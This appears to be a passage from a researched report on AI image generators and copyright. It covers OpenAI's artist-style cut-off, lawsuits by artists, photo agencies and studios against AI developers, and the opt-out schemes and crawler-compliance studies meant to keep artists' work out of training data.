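For two decades the familiar boundary in the United States was 1923, because Congress lengthened copyright by 20 years in 1998 and works from 1923 did not enter the public domain until 2019. Reliance on an old American guide would therefore not explain the 1912 cut-off either.

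The artists newly excluded by the change make it harder to explain by copyright alone. Their last works came between 1912 and early 1924, and they include Klimt, Egon Schiele and Pierre-Auguste Renoir. Nearly all of those who worked until they died were out of copyright by 2024, even under Mexico's term of life plus 100 years. Moving the cut-off reduced OpenAI's exposure mainly for artists who stopped working decades before they died, or whose work was first published long after they made it.

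OpenAI may have wanted a margin for those cases, or for ChatGPT getting dates wrong. A painter who made their last picture in 1911 would have had to live at least another 43 years for their work to be in copyright in a life-plus-70 country in 2024. Few painters live that long after their last picture, so 1912 is a fairly safe cut-off. But 1905 or 1915 would also be fairly safe, so caution explains the choice of an early year better than the choice of 1912 in particular.

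A fixed year is also simpler for a language model, which can compare a date with 1912 without subtracting 100 from the current year. The system prompt that Conitzer and Leben extracted in December 2023 included the current date, so ChatGPT could do the subtraction, but it could have made some mistakes that a fixed year would have avoided. This might explain why OpenAI gave up a rolling cut-off, but not why it chose 1912 rather than 1923.

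The 100-year rule is easier to explain, though this is also conjecture. It may come from rounding up the American 95-year copyright term. If an artist's works were all published soon after they were made, and the last is more than 100 years old, they are all out of copyright in the United States. Or someone at OpenAI may have just picked a round number.

### Works expire and styles do not

Even a cut-off that matched copyright terms exactly would be an odd limit on imitating style, because those terms apply to individual works and usually nobody owns a style. People in France could paint new pictures in flat colour with bold outlines while Matisse was alive, but they gained the right to copy *The Dance* only when his copyright ended there.

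OpenAI's rules applied to an artist's whole career. In the United States, any picture from Picasso's Blue Period (1901 to 1904) is in the public domain if it was published before 1931. ChatGPT still had to replace his name in a request for that style because he worked into the 1970s. In February 2024, an American could lawfully print Matisse's *Landscape viewed from a Window* on a mug but couldn't use his name to get a new landscape from ChatGPT.

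The 1912 rule is stranger when applied to studios, because a studio that stays in business has no last work. LLRX lists nine Mickey Mouse cartoons from 1930 among the works that entered the public domain in the United States in 2026. Disney still releases films, so the rule would have excluded the style of those cartoons as well as that of its newest ones. In the EU, a film's copyright ends 70 years after the death of the last survivor among the principal director, the screenwriter, the dialogue writer and the composer of the film's original music, however long the studio keeps working.

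A date rule makes more sense as a precaution against memorisation, where a model reproduces a particular training picture. Memorisation hardly matters for Goya, because even an exact copy of his work is lawful, but a copy of a Picasso could infringe, so replacing Picasso's name lowers the risk without anyone having to check each output. Conitzer and Leben read the rules roughly this way, as measures to keep copyrighted material out of the pictures.

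The rule is a crude precaution, though. It blocked a Monet haystack, which anyone in Europe has been free to copy since 1997, and it would not have blocked a prompt that described one of Picasso's protected paintings without naming him.

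## The lawsuits by artists, photo agencies and studios

No American court has yet decided, on evidence, whether a company may train an image model on artists' pictures without a licence. Most rulings so far have been about which claims may go forward. Claims about copying a picture or misusing a name have been more successful than claims about style.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In a *New York Times* essay in late 2022, the American cartoonist Sarah Andersen described how Stable Diffusion produced new pictures in her style when someone typed her name. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, the imitations were imperfect but had the signature elements of her comics. In January 2023 she and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site whose DreamUp generator used Stable Diffusion.

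They filed a proposed class action, asking to represent everyone whose work the companies had used. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they accused the companies of copyright infringement, unfair competition, removing copyright information from pictures and violating their rights of publicity. They also accused DeviantArt of breach of contract.

Judge William Orrick dismissed almost all of the artists' claims in October 2023. JD Supra's *Some Stability for AI Defendants* reports that the only claim to survive was one artist's claim that Stability AI had directly infringed her copyright by copying her pictures for training. The artists had also argued that the generated images infringed because the model was trained on their work. According to the law firm Finnegan, Orrick held that they would have to show that those images were substantially similar to the originals.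 So if a user types Andersen's name and gets a comic she never drew, that comic doesn't infringe her copyright merely because her work was in the training data.

Orrick let the artists amend their complaint. In November 2023 they filed a new version that added seven plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train Stable Diffusion.

### What Orrick allowed in 2024

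The companies asked Orrick to dismiss much of the new complaint too. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. His order of 12 August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), let the artists pursue several theories of infringement:

- The companies copied the pictures to train their models. Stability AI and Runway did not ask him to dismiss this claim.
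- A trained model is itself an infringing copy, because the pictures survive in it in mathematical form.
- Giving people the model amounts to distributing the pictures.
- Stability AI and Runway induced users to infringe by releasing a model that was designed to make infringing pictures.

Most of these theories depend on how much of the pictures a model retains. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, said that the company shrank 100,000 gigabytes of pictures to a two-gigabyte file that could reproduce any of them. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte picture would shrink to two bytes, enough to store two letters. Mostaque's statement can't be true of every picture, but the model could still have memorised some.

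DeviantArt cited a study by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and found 109 near-copies, or about 0.03%. Orrick declined to weigh the study before the two sides had gathered evidence.

The artists also submitted pictures that some of the models had produced when prompted with their names. Orrick thought these made it more plausible that the companies had trained on the artists' work. He did not require each picture to match a particular original, because the artists weren't relying on the pictures to prove infringement.

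Orrick dismissed the claim about removing copyright information because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to their work. He also dismissed the contract claim against DeviantArt. The unjust enrichment claim came closest to being about style. The artists told Orrick it was about the model's "ability to mimic Plaintiffs' artistic style", but their complaint described only the use of their works. He therefore treated it as in effect a copyright claim, which state law can't provide, and gave them one last chance to rewrite it.

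### Midjourney's list of 4,700 artists

Midjourney also faces trademark claims, because its chief executive, David Holz, posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where people used its generator. He called it "our style list". The artists say Midjourney also published users' pictures in a "showcase" with some of the artists' names. Five plaintiffs on the list, including Andersen, Ortiz and Rutkowski, sued for false endorsement and for imitating their trade dress, the distinctive look of their work.

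Midjourney replied that the list wasn't false, since nobody disputed that its model could recognise those artists' work. It added that Holz had said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering". Orrick left open whether consumers would think the artists approved of the product. The list alone seems weak evidence that they would, because few people would suppose that 4,700 artists had all agreed to endorse Midjourney. The showcase may be better evidence, since it connected the names with finished pictures.

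For the trade dress claim, the artists had to describe what was distinctive about their work. They said Rutkowski was known for "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", which would fit many other painters. Orrick agreed that they could not protect "gritty fantasy paintings" as such. He let the claim continue because they had combined the descriptions with sample pictures, Midjourney's use of their names, and an allegation that CLIP, which links words to pictures, works as a database of each artist's look. He also acknowledged that, according to a leading trademark treatise, courts have almost always refused to protect an artist's style.

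Andersen's description was more specific, mentioning her comic about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. But those details mostly identify a character, which copyright can protect without trademark law.

Rutkowski's name may matter more to his case than his paintings. The artists brought their main training claims, over the LAION-5B data set, on behalf of six plaintiffs with registered copyrights, and he was not one of them. His remaining claims in that version of the complaint appear to have been over his name and trade dress.

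### The wait until September 2027

The artists amended their complaint again in October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. They are now pursuing copyright claims against all four companies and the trademark claims against Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reported that Orrick extended the schedule on 28 September 2026, for the second time that year. Motions are due by 17 June 2027, and he will hear them on 29 September 2027.

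At that hearing Orrick will consider whether the named artists can represent the class, and whether he can decide any claims without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. He is likely to take up fair use then. There is no trial date, and the date of 8 September 2026 still given on many pages about the case, including JIPEL's, is outdated. Orrick wrote that he did not "expect to grant any further continuances".

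Andersen and Jingna Zhang, a photographer who joined the case in 2023, are also among the artists suing Google over its image model, Imagen. That suit is now part of *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a larger case before Judge Eumi Lee. In March 2026 the schedule still allowed for a summary judgment hearing by 11 September. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026), the plaintiffs had asked to move it to 10 March 2027, or to 90 days after a ruling on class certification if that came sooner.

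### Getty Images in London

The photo agency Getty Images also sued Stability AI in Britain in January 2023, and the case went to a full trial in June 2025. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped the claims of most interest to artists. Tobitt (2025) reported that it withdrew its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty also dropped its claim that the model's outputs infringed its copyright, and a database claim that depended on the others.

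The remaining copyright claim was about supplying the model. British law forbids knowingly importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the numbers that make up Stable Diffusion were such an article, because producing them had involved copying its photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that she accepted that an article need not be a physical object, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy itself, or have stored or contained one. On the evidence, the finished model never had. According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over isolated pictures that older versions of the model had generated with iStock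 or Getty Images watermarks. Those watermarks wrongly connected the pictures with Getty, and Rutkowski has a similar problem with pictures that carry his name.

Smith's finding is unhelpful to the artists in California, who say that Stable Diffusion contains their pictures. But Getty did not argue at trial that the model stored its photographs, so Smith did not have to resolve the dispute that Orrick will face. Judges elsewhere may also disagree with her. Adde notes that a Munich court found OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics.

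Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 but refused Stability AI permission to appeal the trademark ruling, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026. If Getty wins, a company that trains a model abroad could be liable for supplying it in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* points out that the appeal won't settle every British question about AI and copyright. Getty has already abandoned its British claims about training and outputs, but its American suit covers training, and a judge let most of the claims in that suit proceed in April 2026.

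### Why a character is easier to defend than a style

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling it a "bottomless pit of plagiarism", as Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* (2025) reported. Warner Bros. brought a similar case, and the court merged the two that November, according to Law360. These studios have an advantage over most illustrators because much of their case concerns recognisable characters.

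One of JIPEL's example prompts is "Mario eating a slice of pizza in Washington Square Park, watercolor". Mario's cap, moustache and overalls come from Nintendo's games, so Nintendo could point to what the new picture shares with earlier ones, even though the watercolour style isn't Nintendo's and it may never have drawn that scene. If the prompt asked instead for an unknown baker eating pizza, drawn like a Nintendo game, the picture might have the same bright colours and rounded shapes but no character to compare. Copyright in a character can apply even when the style changes, but copying a style doesn't infringe if the picture contains nothing that is protected.

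Evidence that a program's output closely resembles the plaintiffs' work can help a copyright claim survive a motion to dismiss. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. that Hailuo AI, a program from the Chinese company MiniMax, could make near-perfect likenesses of their characters. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that the judge allowed claims of both direct infringement and secondary infringement, which means responsibility for what users do. In Andersen's case, Orrick had dismissed the claim over generated images in 2023 because the artists hadn't shown similar resemblances.

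Character claims still have problems. Generated pictures vary, so the studios will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Users also write the prompts and may change the pictures afterwards, which Midjourney cites in disputing the claim that it contributed to their infringement. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider. Midjourney says there is no evidence that it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

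The studios reply that *Cox* does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that they also say Midjourney's motion does not address a separate theory, vicarious liability. That theory applies to someone who profits from an infringement they could have stopped. A win for Midjourney on *Cox* could weaken Andersen's claim that Stability AI and Runway induced users to infringe.

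Midjourney denies wrongdoing and argues that the studios' films and shows make up only a small fraction of the billions of images used in training, The Express Tribune reported. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure that will let the studios check that claim. It requires Midjourney to give their lawyers a complete copy of the data behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. As of mid-October, the judge had not ruled on the *Cox* motion, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

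### Book covers and car photographs

A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his copyrighted art. His case resembles the earlier example of an illustrator who loses commissions to 500 imitations, except that he said Hachette had copied particular works. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed his claims because he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art. Although he alleged that Hachette had used AI, he still had to identify what had been copied from his work. The headline of Law360's report, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, suggests that he may get another chance.

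EVOX Productions faces the same difficulty with photographs of cars. In July 2026 it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 photographs that it says were used to train Stable Diffusion. In motions filed on 12 October, Stability AI argued that EVOX's claim over the outputs was trying to own a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

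Stability AI has a good argument if the outputs share only a plain background, even light and the car's shape with EVOX's photographs. Many car photographers use that background and light to show the product clearly, and the manufacturer designed the shape. But copyright can protect a photographer's combination of angle, lighting and composition, as it protected the combination of choices in Saul Steinberg's drawing of New York. EVOX would have a stronger case if it could match a generated picture to a particular photograph with the same shadows and reflections.

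Even if Stability AI defeats the claim about the look, EVOX still has a claim that the company copied its photographs for training. Stability AI says the copying was fair use and that EVOX sued too late, because Stable Diffusion and its training data were public by October 2022, more than three years before the suit. If the judge agrees that EVOX sued too late, other artists who have not sued over the early models may also be too late, although a pending class action can sometimes pause the deadline for the people it would cover. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

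### Market dilution

Under the theory of market dilution, a flood of new pictures can harm an artist by lowering demand for their work, even if none of the pictures copies it. This is broader than the harm in an ordinary copyright case, where a pirated print replaces a sale of the real one. Dilution is not a separate legal claim, but it could weaken a developer's defence that training is fair use, because fair use depends partly on market effects.

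Market dilution could connect style imitation to copyright law. In the example of the 500 covers in an illustrator's style, the covers don't infringe copyright, so the illustrator has no copyright claim against the publisher. But the developer may have copied the illustrator's pictures to train its model. If market dilution counts in deciding fair use, the illustrator can cite the covers to argue that this copying was not fair.

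The U.S. Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on training released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It expected some training to be fair use and some not, depending on what the developer copied, how it obtained the works, and what the model is for. The Office counted dilution as a market harm, including harm from outputs in a similar style, along with sales lost to close substitutes and lost licence fees. It reasoned that the statute refers to the effect on a work's market and doesn't limit this to the effect of copies. But it acknowledged that the theory was new, and judges don't have to follow its view.

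In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria took the same approach in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors whose books Meta had used to train its language models. He thought such models could "enable the rapid generation of countless works that compete with the originals", as quoted in Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. Meta still won, because the authors presented no evidence that this had happened to their books. Chhabria wrote that they had made the wrong arguments and that other authors might do better.

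Judge William Alsup had rejected the theory two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which also concerned books. He compared the authors' objection to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He held that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

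Alsup's comparison fits a single painter who studies Rutkowski's pictures and then competes with him. It fits less well when one model serves millions of people, as Chhabria also thought. But the legal question is about the market for the works the developer copied, so scale alone does not settle it. Losing a commission for a new picture does not clearly harm the market for an artist's existing pictures. An illustrator who sells prints or licenses existing pictures may therefore find dilution easier to prove than one who lives mainly on commissions, even if both lose the same income.

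Prompts could supply some of the missing evidence. Tens of thousands of requests naming Rutkowski suggest that people wanted work like his in particular, whereas requests for "fantasy art" do not. He would still have to show that some of those people would otherwise have paid for his pictures.

### The first appeal on AI training

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether copying to train AI was fair use, and decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote training material using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

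Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, and not the headnotes copied to train it. Copying for training can therefore infringe even when the output contains nothing protected, and the same could be true of an image model whose pictures imitate only an artist's style.

The case is otherwise a poor guide to image models. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's AI was not generative, that the headnotes involved relatively little creativity, and that the product competed directly with Westlaw. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, so Thomson Reuters could point to a direct competitor instead of a large volume of AI output in general. The Philadelphia court also can't bind the California judges hearing most of the image cases.

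Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong about the headnotes and did fair use a disservice.

Judge Lee also has the Google case, so her handling of *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about music, may be more informative for artists. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists a fair use hearing for 21 October 2026.

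### Where the cases stand

| Case | Main theory | Ruling so far | Next date or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Training, copies inside the model, artists' names | Main copyright and trademark claims survived in August 2024 | Hearing on 29 September 2027; no trial date |
| Artists' case against Google | Training | No fair use ruling as of March 2026 | Plaintiffs proposed a hearing by 10 March 2027 |
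| *Getty v. Stability AI* (UK) | Supplying the model; watermarks | Copyright claim failed and trademark claim partly succeeded in November 2025 | Court of Appeal judgment, after a hearing due in November 2026 |
| *Disney v. Midjourney* | Characters in outputs; training | No ruling on infringement | Ruling on the *Cox* motion |
| Hachette book covers | Covers derived from an artist's work | Dismissed in July 2026 | Possible new complaint |
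| *EVOX v. Stability AI* | Training; similar car photographs | None | Hearing on 11 January 2027 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training; market dilution | Meta won in June 2025 for lack of evidence of harm | None on dilution |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training; pirated copies | Training was fair use, the pirated library was not | Settled |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Training a competing product | Not fair use, on appeal in September 2026 | Remaining issues in the trial court |

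## Opt-out schemes for training data

While the American lawsuits continue, artists who want to keep their work out of training data mostly rely on opt-outs, which are notices telling developers not to train on a work. An opt-out can make unlicensed training unlawful in the European Union, but in the United States it is mainly a request.

### Where an opt-out can fail

Suppose an illustrator has 300 captioned pictures on her own website, and other people have posted 700 more copies of her work elsewhere. She has to state her objection where a developer will look, but she can do this only on pages she controls. Many artists also keep their portfolios on services that don't let them change the relevant settings.

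The notice then has to reach the crawler, the program that copies content from web pages, before the work is copied. OpenAI did not announce the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023, so nobody could block it by name before then. LAION had downloaded pictures to build its data set two years earlier.

The developer also has to apply the notice to copies on other sites. An opt-out on the artist's own site doesn't cover copies on Pinterest, one of the sites that supplied Stable Diffusion's training pictures. The illustrator's opt-out would leave 700 copies in the training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 began to imitate modern artists at an average of 212 pictures, less than a third of that number. Some of the 700 may be duplicates, but removing the other 300 would probably do little to prevent imitation.

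Developers generally apply opt-outs to their next model, because they can't simply delete an artist's pictures from a finished one, and training it again without them would be expensive. People who have already downloaded Stable Diffusion can keep using the version they have.

### Site signals, registries, metadata and forms

The most common signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that particular crawlers should avoid. To keep GPTBot off a whole site, the owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /". The file was designed to reduce the load on servers, and following it is voluntary.

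A robots.txt file controls crawlers' visits to a site, but not what happens to the pictures afterwards. This causes trouble when one crawler serves two purposes. Google's crawler collects pages for both search and AI, so blocking it would also remove an illustrator from search results. Google recognises a second name, Google-Extended, which site owners can disallow to refuse AI training only. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has proposed a more general solution. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the proposal adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training.

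The art site DeviantArt proposed the "NoAI" tag, which marks a single page as off limits for training. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites.

Spawning, a company started by artists, introduced a file called ai.txt, which developers are meant to check when they download a picture. That suits a data set like LAION-5B, which contains links and captions but no pictures. If an artist changed her mind after LAION had recorded a link, a developer who downloaded the picture later would see the new preference. Spawning also built a registry where artists could list works they wanted left out, and Stability AI agreed in 2022 to use it for Stable Diffusion 3.

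An artist can also put the notice inside the image file. The photo industry's IPTC metadata standard, for example, has a field for data mining permissions. Unlike a robots.txt rule, this notice stays with the file when someone copies it to another site, but many sites strip metadata from uploads, and screenshots don't include it.

| Method | What it covers | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Pages on one site | Misses copies elsewhere; crawlers can ignore it |
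| NoAI tag | One marked page | Few sites use it; crawlers can ignore it |
| ai.txt | Media on one site, checked at download | Works only if the developer checks it |
| Blocking by the server | Visits from crawlers the server recognises | Misses disguised crawlers; may also block search engines |
| Registry | Listed addresses or pictures | Developers must consult it; altered copies are hard to match |
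| Metadata in the file | The file and its intact copies | Lost in screenshots and many uploads |
| Company form | Works submitted to one company | The artist must repeat it for every company |

### How many artists know about robots.txt

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earn money from it. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% of the artists who were new to it said they would probably use it. Only 38 artists had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, and 27 of them had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

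The researchers recruited participants through artists' social and professional networks, and 83% of those surveyed had already taken some action in response to AI. Many used Glaze, a tool that alters a picture's pixels to hinder imitation. Awareness among artists in general may therefore be even lower.

The team also examined the websites of 1,182 artists listed by two American associations. Most used one of eight hosting services, and the host usually decided what robots.txt contained. About a fifth were on ArtStation, which did not let artists edit the file. ArtStation's file did not disallow AI crawlers, though the site made automated visitors pass a test. Artists on paid Wix plans could edit the file, but none had. The researchers tried editing it themselves and found the controls confusing.

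Squarespace offered a single button to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had pressed it. Carbonmade disallowed two AI crawlers by default, and the setting was in place for 100% of its artists. Carbonmade's artists were probably no more opposed to AI than Squarespace's, so the default seems to affect whether crawlers are disallowed far more than the artists' opinions do.

Large websites have reacted faster, partly because they have staff to do it. By October 2024, 12% to 14% of the biggest sites in the study fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of other popular sites. But 484 popular sites had removed restrictions on GPTBot since August 2023, and many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Blocking a crawler can therefore be a step towards getting paid for a publisher, but an individual illustrator has much less to bargain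 with.

### Which crawlers comply

To test compliance, Liu's team set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, then logged visits for six months from September 2024. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited complied, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Common Crawl, whose web archive many developers use for training. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but downloaded the pages anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks about them, visited once without reading the file, although it complied in a separate test.

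Smaller services were much less likely to follow robots.txt. The researchers asked third-party apps in ChatGPT's store to open the test pages, and identified 23 crawlers behind them. Only one read robots.txt and followed it, and 20 never requested the file. These crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question, not to collect training data, so they are weaker evidence of how training crawlers behave.

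The results for large developers are encouraging, and better than the artists expected. But the researchers identified crawlers by their declared names and internet addresses, so they would not have counted a crawler posing as an ordinary browser. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites other research that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some used false identities.

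Site owners can also refuse to send pages to a crawler. In October 2024, 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way. Cloudflare lets its customers turn on blocking with one button, which takes less skill than editing robots.txt, but only 5.7% of the popular sites on its network whose settings researchers could determine had done so. Blocking gives stronger protection against crawlers the server recognises, but it doesn't protect copies of an artist's work on Pinterest.

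### OpenAI's form and Media Manager

When OpenAI announced DALL·E 3 in September 2023, it also offered artists a form to exclude their pictures from the training of future image models. Artists had to submit a copy of each picture with a description. At two minutes per picture, an illustrator with 300 pictures would need ten hours to opt out of one company's training. OpenAI suggested that people with many pictures block its web crawler, GPTBot, instead. Neither method changed DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had already trained.

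In May 2024 OpenAI promised a more convenient tool, Media Manager, which would let creators claim their works and choose whether OpenAI could train on them. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that it would be ready by 2025. OpenAI said the tool would identify copyrighted text, pictures, audio and video "across multiple sources", which might have solved the problem of copies on other people's sites.

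OpenAI missed its deadline for Media Manager, its opt-out tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the company had last mentioned the tool the previous August, when a spokesperson said it was still in development. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority". OpenAI does not appear to have released the tool since.

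Even a working version would have required creators to find and use it. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a scheme that certifies AI companies for licensing their training data, told TechCrunch that most creators "will never even hear about it". He expected companies to cite it in their defence anyway.

### The EU's machine-readable reservation

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns and other information. Article 3 covers scientific research organisations, and Article 4 covers everyone, including companies. Both require lawful access to the works. Rights holders can opt out only from the Article 4 exception, by reserving their rights in a work.

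In Germany, a reservation of rights for works online counts only if it is machine-readable. The case of Robert Kneschke, a Berlin stock photographer, partly concerned what counts as machine-readable. In 2021, while building its data set of 5.85 billion captioned links, LAION downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's website. Software checked whether the picture matched its caption, and LAION kept the link and the caption but not the picture. The agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued LAION over the download.

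Kneschke has lost twice in Hamburg, in September 2024 and on appeal in December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces a Federal Court of Justice press release that gives the appeal court's reasoning. The judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph, but held that both exceptions covered the copying. They considered comparing a picture with its caption to be data mining, whatever anyone later did with the data set. They also found that the agency's prohibition was in ordinary prose, and that Kneschke had not shown that a machine could have read it in 2021.

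That reasoning could lead to a different answer for a later download. Language models can now detect a ban on bots in a website's terms, and the lower court had suggested in 2024 that this ability might make ordinary prose machine-readable. But if every site words its ban differently, developers have to interpret millions of them, and artists can't be sure theirs will count. Artists can reduce that risk by also using robots.txt.

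The ruling on research may matter more. The judges accepted LAION as a research organisation even though commercial developers can use its data set. Since the research exception allows no opt-out, LAION could have downloaded the photograph even if the agency had used robots.txt. But a company that follows LAION's links to train a commercial model makes its own copies and has to rely on Article 4, which does not cover works whose rights holders have validly opted out.

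Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy but said the court would have to refer any unresolved question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision, though a referral could delay a final answer much longer.

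The EU's Court of Justice already has a related case, a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google over its chatbot Gemini. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 2026), the court's adviser recommended that it not answer the questions about training. One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He still gave his view, which KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports is that Article 4 usually covers training if the developer has lawful access to the works and avoids obvious pirate sites. His opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such opinions. If they agree with him, artists in the EU will depend heavily on reservations, because unlicensed training will usually be lawful without one.

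### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for following copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The European Commission counts large text-to-image models as general-purpose in its guidelines. Companies must also publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027.

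A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to make their crawlers follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Liu and colleagues found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose after August 2024 and linked the rise to the Act, whose draft code already mentioned robots.txt. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

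The Act could therefore make obeying robots.txt nearly compulsory for developers in the EU, but it doesn't give artists an easy way to check whether developers comply. The training summary describes sources broadly, without listing individual pictures. The illustrator could learn that a developer had crawled a large art site, but not whether it had used her pictures.

Companies and rights holders also disagree over which other signals developers should have to recognise. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry group's website, Wham (2026) urges the Commission to support international standards rather than mandate opt-out mechanisms he considers ineffective. A common standard would also help artists, who would have to state their objection only once. But while the standard is being negotiated, developers can keep ignoring the signals it may eventually include.

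### Britain drops its preferred option

The British government consulted between December 2024 and February 2025 on a similar exception for commercial training, with an opt-out, and called it the preferred option. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed it. Of more than 10,000 respondents, 3% supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Consultation respondents are not a representative sample, but the result left the government with little support among the people the opt-out was meant to protect.

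The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026. The same day, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option". The government also promised to review the tools creators have for controlling their work online. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed the change in *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. She thought an opt-out would have been unworkable and unfair to individual rights holders.

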